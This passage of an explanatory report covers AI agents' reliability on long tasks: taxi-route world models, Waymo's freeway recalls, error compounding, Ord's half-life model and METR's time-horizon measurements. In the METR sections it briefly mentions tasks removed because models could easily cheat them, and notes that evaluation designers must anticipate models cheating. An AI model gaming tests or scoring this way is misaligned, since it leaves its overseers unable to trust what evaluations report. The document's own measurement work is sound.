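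Today's language models would answer her sensibly. They learned from millions of people's writing instead of two people's chat, and much of that writing reports what happened when somebody tried something. Bender and Koller could reply that a useful answer does not prove understanding, but an agent needs useful answers to act well. The complaint also applies poorly to a model with tools, because an agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is in direct contact with what it is working on. Brooks's principle suits this agent well, even though he had physical sensors in mind. But a model that advises on a leaking roof from the owner's description still depends on what the owner noticed.

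### A street map learned from taxi rides

An agent has to rely on its world model for what it cannot observe, and an experiment on taxi routes seemed to show how bad such a model can be. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes as strings of moves such as north or south-east. Without providing a map, they trained networks of the same type as GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next move. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering.

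Nearly every move the networks predicted was legal, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. But legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for a thousand. A program that chooses columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

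They therefore compared pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Both routes can be continued in the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. The random-walk network failed this test about half the time, and the shortest-route network did far worse. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

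The weakness appeared when the shortest-route network had to take detours. Replacing 1 percent of its moves with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent. The random-walk network handled detours much better, with 74 percent of its routes still valid when three quarters of its moves were replaced.

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network after all. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90 percent accuracy. The network also used this map. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection, the network usually chose the move that would have been right from the new position.

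The network made errors because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger. This happened mostly when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1 percent of the training data, compared with 5.4 percent of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

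The original diagnosis holds for the shortest-route network, in which the same method could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections. The training data seems to have made most of the difference. Random walks go down every street and include many recoveries from bad turns, while shortest routes keep to the efficient streets. Much published writing resembles shortest routes, since textbooks and finished programs leave out the author's mistakes. If the comparison holds, a language model would learn a better world model from practice, including failed attempts, than from polished text alone. All the taxi networks also navigated without seeing their surroundings, whereas a real driver who loses count of the blocks can read a street sign.

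Work on other models has had similarly mixed results. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Language models have a related problem with new information in their prompts. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models formed a suitable representation of such information but sometimes failed to use it.

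Video models can produce a convincing scene without getting the physics right. In early 2025 Saman Motamed and colleagues gave several models the opening seconds of filmed experiments, such as falling dominoes, and compared their continuations with the real footage. The models predicted the physics poorly, and those with the most realistic images were not the most accurate. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene that a user can walk around in. If the user turns away from an object and looks back within about a minute, the object is usually still there. This is an improvement in consistency, but most plans cover more than a minute.

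For robots, a rough world model can be good enough to act on. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move a cup, it predicts the results of many possible motions and chooses the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It carries out the start of that motion, then looks again and repeats the process. In laboratories that were not in its training recordings, it succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of its attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Looking often keeps its prediction errors from growing, just as frequent measurement does in the control of a chaotic system.

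### Skills that nobody can explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave tacit skill its name, starts *Tacit Knowing* (1962) from "things that we know but cannot tell". Cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, and some have an entirely wrong idea of it. The same is true of intellectual skills. Lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated and recognised the man only from a film of him walking.

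Skills like these were a serious obstacle for programmers who had to write down rules. But Polanyi also explained that pupils learn such skills from a teacher's examples and instructions, and discover through practice what the teacher could not tell them. Machine learning works in much the same way. Nobody gave face-recognition networks a list of the features that distinguish one face from another, but by 2014 the best networks matched pairs of photographs about as accurately as people do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a program had learned Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle, using trial and error to balance a simulated one and ride it to a goal.

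AI can learn a skill that people can't put into words if there is data to learn it from. That data is easier to collect for some skills than for others. Faces, voices and X-rays can be recorded, but a plumber who feels that a thread is about to strip leaves no record of that feeling.

### The long test on the road

Driving has tested these ideas for longer than almost any other task. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would struggle with tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Within six years Google's experimental cars were driving in ordinary traffic. Optimists then expected too much too soon. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road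 by the following year.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driver-assistance system for five years, attributes the delay to what he calls the "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 made him think the problem was nearly solved. But a demonstration only needs a system that works 90 percent of the time, or one nine, while a product may need 99.999 percent, or five nines. As a rule of thumb, Karpathy said, each further nine takes about as much work as the last, and he estimated that his team gained two or three in five years.

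Progress is slow but not hopeless, because if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, steady work makes failures exponentially rarer. But failures also become exponentially harder to find. A team has to drive about a thousand miles to see a failure that occurs once in a thousand miles, and about a hundred million miles to see one that occurs once in a hundred million.

A large fleet can drive that far. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

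By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. It also calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. The company made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The comparisons exclude freeways, and the record is still too short to show much about deaths alone, because only about three people would die in 270 million miles of human driving at the average American rate.

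The number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars complete almost eight nines' worth of miles without a serious crash, but about two nines' worth without needing help. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, and Hubbard found the same rate in the previous quarter. Serious crashes are rare partly because the cars can stop and ask a person what to do, so they don't have to understand everything they meet.

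### Closed lanes

Stopping is harder on a freeway. In June, Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reported that Waymo had suspended freeway trips after more than a dozen such incidents. The company changed its software and resumed the trips at the end of July, but eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6, and three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

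Another car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways everywhere. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars. The remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents from October onwards. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem that a software update had already fixed.

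Sceptics can fairly cite these events, but the usual rare-case argument does not quite fit them, because Waymo's cars have far more experience of rare events than any person. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years has less than a 1 percent chance of meeting a given event that occurs once in 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet would have met it two or three times on average, and the company can use each encounter to improve every car. Human drivers do well in rare cases because they can often handle a situation the first time they see it. For example, a learner who has never seen a rolling roadblock knows what police are for and can work out not to overtake them.

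More data therefore helps with rare cases one kind at a time, so it helps less when there are many rare kinds. If there were 10,000 kinds of event, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a car would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Waymo's cars in California, which drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, would have met more than 3,000 such events, most of them of a kind the fleet had seen at most a few times.

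Simulation can provide more examples of rare events. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3 that can generate scenes its cars have almost never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. But someone has to think to request each scene, and the freeway incidents of the following autumn involved nothing more unusual than traffic cones. A better remedy would be a car that can reason about an unfamiliar scene using the kind of general knowledge language models have, but it is hard to do this reliably within a second or two at freeway speed.

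### Robots in the home

General-purpose robots are at an earlier stage than driverless cars. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and its main task is to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle objects that are often soft, slippery or breakable. Household robots also have much less data to learn from. π0.5, a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, plus a much larger amount of other data, such as images and text from the web.

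The results still suggest that data can replace some local knowledge. π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes. It performed better when it had learned from more homes, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. Most differences between kitchens do not change how to put a plate in a sink.

Brooks doubts that this approach will give robots skilled hands. In a 2025 essay he objected that developers were training humanoid robots on videos of people at work, which record how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no established way to record what those receptors sense. In his 1990 paper he had argued from evolution that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence. Life took about three billion years to produce insects, whereas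 people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already move about and react. Language models reversed that order by learning to write before any robot could reliably clear a table, but his claim that moving and sensing are harder has held up better.

A robot working in someone's home would need local, unwritten and rare knowledge. More data, including recordings of touch if engineers find a way to make them, should improve its skill. Access to the house and a memory of it would let the robot learn where the family keeps the good glasses. But neither has yet made machines respond dependably to situations unlike any they have met, such as a child hiding in the laundry basket. Developers get around this by involving a person. In October 2025, when the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid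 robot for the home, it said its employees could operate NEO remotely for chores the robot had not yet learned.

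## How errors add up over long tasks

An agent can have the facts it needs and a sensible plan and still fail, because a long plan gives it many chances to slip. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of finishing is then

$$P = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right will finish a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time, a 69-step task half the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. Sceptics conclude that small errors will make long plans fail. A detailed world makes failure more likely, since every warped board or slanted screw adds a step that could go wrong.

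The same formula can also support optimism. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

At 99 percent accuracy per step, the longest feasible task is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes it ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore hide progress. Halving the error rate doubles the feasible length, but a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and then to 0.25 percent hardly shows in a test of single steps.

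The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent makes mistakes on 1 percent of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1 percent of its steps leave a lasting error, and it can manage 693 steps instead of 69. The formula also applies only when the steps depend on one another, since a mistake in one of a thousand separate mathematics problems doesn't affect the other 999. METR would not count a thousand such problems, each an hour long, as a thousand-hour task, because many people could easily work on them in parallel.

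### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each token as input for the next. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides, which define $e$ as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then $(1-e)^n$, "assuming independence of errors". LeCun accepted that training makes $e$ smaller but thought it could never eliminate the problem.

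Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is about whether real systems meet its assumptions. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives a reason to doubt that they do. A model that reasons in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer it has written, so a longer text can be more likely to end with a correct answer. LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But he still treated language models as essentially a dead end in a talk reported by Brown University (2026). By then, his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over a billion dollars to develop world models instead.

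If one token in a thousand introduced an error that a model couldn't fix, the model would get a 10,000-token proof right about once in 22,000 attempts. AI models now find long proofs that computers have checked line by line, so either errors are far rarer than that or the models recover from most of them. Recovery certainly plays a part, because a proof checker reports faulty steps and the model can try again. Kwa and colleagues also saw recovery in their transcripts of failed runs, where newer models adapted to their mistakes much better and were less likely to repeat an action that had not worked.

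The parity objection applies to LeCun's formula too, since a carpenter would never finish a house if every slip were final.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord tested the idea on METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

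$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $T_{50}$, the agent's half-life, is its 50 percent time horizon. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

$$T_{80} = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322\,T_{50}.$$

Under this model, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of getting through each of three equal stretches has a 51 percent chance of getting through all three. For the same reason, an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both.

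If the risk of failure were constant, a model's 50 percent horizon would be 3.1 times as long as its 80 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 paper, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, and the gap later widened. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, put the 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven. For Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon at just over one hour.

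The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes. The first is about four and a half times the second, even though the risk of failure is constant within every task. This happens because the hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it from falling as quickly at long lengths.

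Repeated runs support this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, according to METR, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3 percent of the time. Similarly, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts, and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25 percent of tasks. With the same 61 percent chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2 percent of them.

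Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell to nine hours and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

An agent that always fails certain tasks probably lacks something those tasks require, and more attempts will not help. Such consistent failures fit the argument from detail better than random errors do. Length itself is also less of an obstacle than $p^n$ suggests, because the agent can often finish other tasks of the same length.

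### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^\kappa}$, in which the risk of failure can change with time. The risk is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower overall risk, but their $\kappa$ was not systematically different. A value of 0.6 makes the 80 percent horizon about 6.6 times shorter than the 50 percent one, which is closer to the gaps METR found. Ord withdrew his constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

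If people become less likely to fail as a task goes on, they may be better than AI at repairing their mistakes, which would be an important advantage. Ord had noticed this difference between people and AI in 2025. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant, their success rate would have halved with every further hour and a half, and they would have completed only 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

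But a falling curve does not show that any single attempt becomes safer. In a box of good and bad light bulbs, the failure rate drops over time even if no bulb improves, because the bad ones burn out first. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can occur even when the risk within each task is constant or rising, provided that tasks differ enough. Ord had warned of this in a footnote to his original paper, and added that the human curve might only reflect a mix of people of different ability. So the comparison between people and AI remains unsettled.

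The uncertainty is greatest for tasks that demand high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring this horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole collection contained in early 2026.

### Testing execution alone

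Controlled experiments can separate the length of a task from its difficulty. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model only had to carry out these steps, because it was given all the knowledge and the plan it needed.

Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. But after 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, was less than 50 percent likely to have the correct total. A model with 99 percent accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. Scale therefore improves how reliably a model follows a plan, as well as its knowledge.

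Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the assumption of a constant risk. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this *self-conditioning*, and it makes sense for a system trained to predict what comes next, since a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more of them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but mistakes in the record made even these models less accurate.

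Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also helped when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than a few without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 at 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A short program could do the same sums perfectly, and the test gave no credit for correcting a mistake later. But the test shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has the plan and can do each step on its own.

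Zhao also found that models were less likely to get the same early steps right when more steps followed. At each step, the models updated a number by multiplying it by the next entry in one list and adding the next entry in another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

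Most of the loss for Qwen3-8B, and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists in the prompt, though for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to the level of the short task. An eight-hour task can therefore be harder than two four-hour tasks in a row, even if it consists of the same steps. Dividing the task is the remedy, but somebody has to know the correct value at the halfway point.

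Other studies from 2026 disagree about how reliability declines. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of task and found that $p^n$ described their results well. The per-step reliability $p$ rose with model size but levelled off below 1. Mittal projects a success rate of 42 percent for tasks as long as those in GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 24 percent over a hundred steps. *Beyond pass@1*, with 23,392 runs, reports that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks get longer, and that the decline depends on the kind of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which systematically lengthens tasks, also finds that the breaking point varies between domains.

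Mittal infers that collapse is inevitable once a task is long enough. That is true for any fixed per-step success rate $p$ below 1, including a person's, but how long the task must be matters a great deal. A success rate of 24 percent over a hundred steps means an error on about 1.4 percent of steps, and halving that error rate would raise success to 49 percent.

### A million steps without an error

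Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a language model solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen the accuracy of reasoning models collapse. The system made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

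The researchers split the task into single moves. Each call to the model contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and requested only the next move and the resulting position. It left out all earlier moves, so old mistakes could not make new ones more likely. The system repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning.

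If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the answer that first leads by $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 99.9 percent and $k$ is 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is 99.9 percent. Without voting, the chance would be less than one in $10^{450}$. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need slightly more voting.

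Voting has to happen at every step. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final total hardly increased the number of steps a model could handle. Meyerson and colleagues explain that such votes are inefficient because two long answers rarely match in every detail, so the computation needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of steps in each answer.

The mistakes also have to be reasonably independent. Even in this uniform puzzle, a few moves had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle instantly, but they were testing whether a language model could follow a plan for a million steps. It did, which refutes the claim that small errors must make every long plan fail.

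The method works only if someone knows how to divide the task into steps before it starts, a short text can describe everything relevant about the current state, and the right answer to each step is more common than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way.

Building Salvatier's staircase meets none of these requirements at first. The builder discovers some steps of the job only by getting others wrong, and a description of the boards written before he noticed the warping would have left it out. Voting corrects random errors, but a thousand copies of a model working from that description would all assume the board was straight and vote for the wrong cut.

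Looking at the real board can supply it. When such checks are quick and the agent can undo its mistakes, $p^n$ makes a long task look much riskier than it is. The formula is much more accurate when mistakes stay hidden. A manager who misjudges what customers want may not find out for a year, and by then the company has hired staff, signed contracts and built a product based on that mistake.

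## Tasks without clear goals or fast feedback

Whether a mistake stays hidden depends more on the kind of task than on its length. A *messy task* has an unclear goal, slow or missing feedback, changing conditions or mistakes with serious consequences. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes over a million moves, but the goal never changes, the disks stay where the player puts them, and a program can check every move. Replying to an angry customer may take only five minutes, but it is messy. The firm may not have said whether it would rather save money or keep the customer, each message changes the situation, and the agent cannot take back a bad one.

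Each of these features makes the world's detail harder to deal with. If the goal is unclear, it is also unclear which facts matter. If conditions change, the facts an agent has stored go out of date. Without feedback, an agent doesn't learn what it has overlooked, and when mistakes are unacceptable, it can't find out by trial and error. Nobody can count the relevant facts in a task, but researchers can rate how messy it is, so these ratings are the closest thing to a measurement of the difficulty that the sceptics describe.

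### Rating tasks for messiness

Researchers at METR made the first such ratings for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. Of its 170 tasks, 66 were single steps of up to 30 seconds, 97 took people between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

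To see how far this result might apply to real work, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no features and counted the yeses. The features included whether the situation was novel, whether it changed while the agent worked, whether the agent could run out of some resource, whether it could make an irreversible mistake, and whether it had to look for information the instructions left out.

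Models did worse on messier tasks than their length alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, so an agent predicted to succeed half the time based on task length would succeed only about 18 percent of the time if the task was four points messier than average. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues guessed that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their result is weak evidence about tasks that messy. If each extra point always lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, seven extra points would take a 50 percent rate below zero. The effect must level off somewhere, but these data don't show where.

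The comparison is also between AI on messy tasks and AI on tidy ones, and people may find messy tasks harder too. We can't tell from the human times, because they come only from successful attempts. In the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded. If people failed more often on the messy tasks, they share part of the AI models' difficulty.

The trend over time is less favourable to the sceptics. Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and found that success rates rose at a similar pace in both. They saw no sign of a plateau in the messier group, where a ceiling imposed by detail should have appeared first. This is evidence against a low ceiling for mildly messy work, though even the messier group included only tasks that a program could score.

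Another experiment used tasks from METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in the code as the people who maintained it, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. A maintainer remembers earlier bugs, knows where to look, and can tell whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The AI agents' results were consistent with their time horizons only when task length was measured by the contractors' times.

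### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring can also miss part of what a task requires. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the project maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but when someone reviewed the code as a maintainer would, none of it was ready to use. It often did the main job correctly but lacked tests of its own or adequate documentation, or was hard to read. The reviewer estimated that fixing the code that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer would need for the whole task.

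The sample was small and the model is now old, but METR reported a similar gap in March 2026 after asking maintainers to review changes written by a larger set of AI models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

Whether this failure will last depends on what was wrong with the code. Programs can already check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover, so developers can write those standards down and train models to meet them. A maintainer may also reject a change because it makes next year's plans harder to carry out, and no automatic test can detect that unless somebody has recorded the plans. The same rating counts both complaints as messiness, but only the second requires knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get.

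### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, models completed nearly all the tasks in METR's collection, and their few failures did not show where their limits were. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the number literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore added tasks that would take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

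*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons, still measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when they doubled every seven months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, whereas the longest horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

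Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she saw the estimate for Opus 4.6 and called her prediction much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original figure, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the new tasks are harder. A single estimate near the top of the scale can evidently mislead even someone who knows the method well.

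For the update, METR also tested models' judgment on decisions that no program can mark right or wrong. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. METR described the models of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models did worse than people at scoring the quality of philosophical arguments.

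Designing an evaluation is messy because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how models might cheat, and wait for someone else's opinion of the result. Scoring an argument is less messy, since the model receives the whole argument in writing and nothing changes while it reads. It is hard mainly because there is no agreed procedure for deciding how good an argument is. Models' shortfall on this task suggests that they can lack judgment even when they have all the facts.

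Models are improving on these tasks too, but it is hard to say how fast. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check. When a task can be checked automatically, a program can score thousands of attempts overnight. A researcher has to read each proposed evaluation, and another researcher may disagree with the grade. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time.

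### Criticisms of the graph

METR's graph of time horizons is one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI, so errors in it matter well beyond METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Critics often say the tasks are unrealistic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a machine can score select for clearly defined work. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own researchers' work. METR's quality control adds to this selection. *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that when METR revised the collection in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because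 the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. Those are good reasons to remove a task from a test, but employees still have to do jobs with confusing instructions.

Kwa and colleagues had tried to answer this kind of criticism by repeating their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. They again found an exponential trend, with an even shorter doubling time. This is good evidence against the view that the growth comes from artificial puzzles, but it doesn't answer Naam's criticism, because SWE-bench Verified also scores answers automatically.

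The human times are a weaker part of the method. METR's revised collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five, so researchers had estimated the rest. METR estimates that four fifths of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four fifths of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data are likely to be too large, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, which would make the best models' horizons too long. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

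Accounting for failed attempts pushes the estimate the other way. Recorded task lengths exclude these attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. It also found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

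It is easy to see why. Suppose the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, so that after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \, 2^{t/D}.$$

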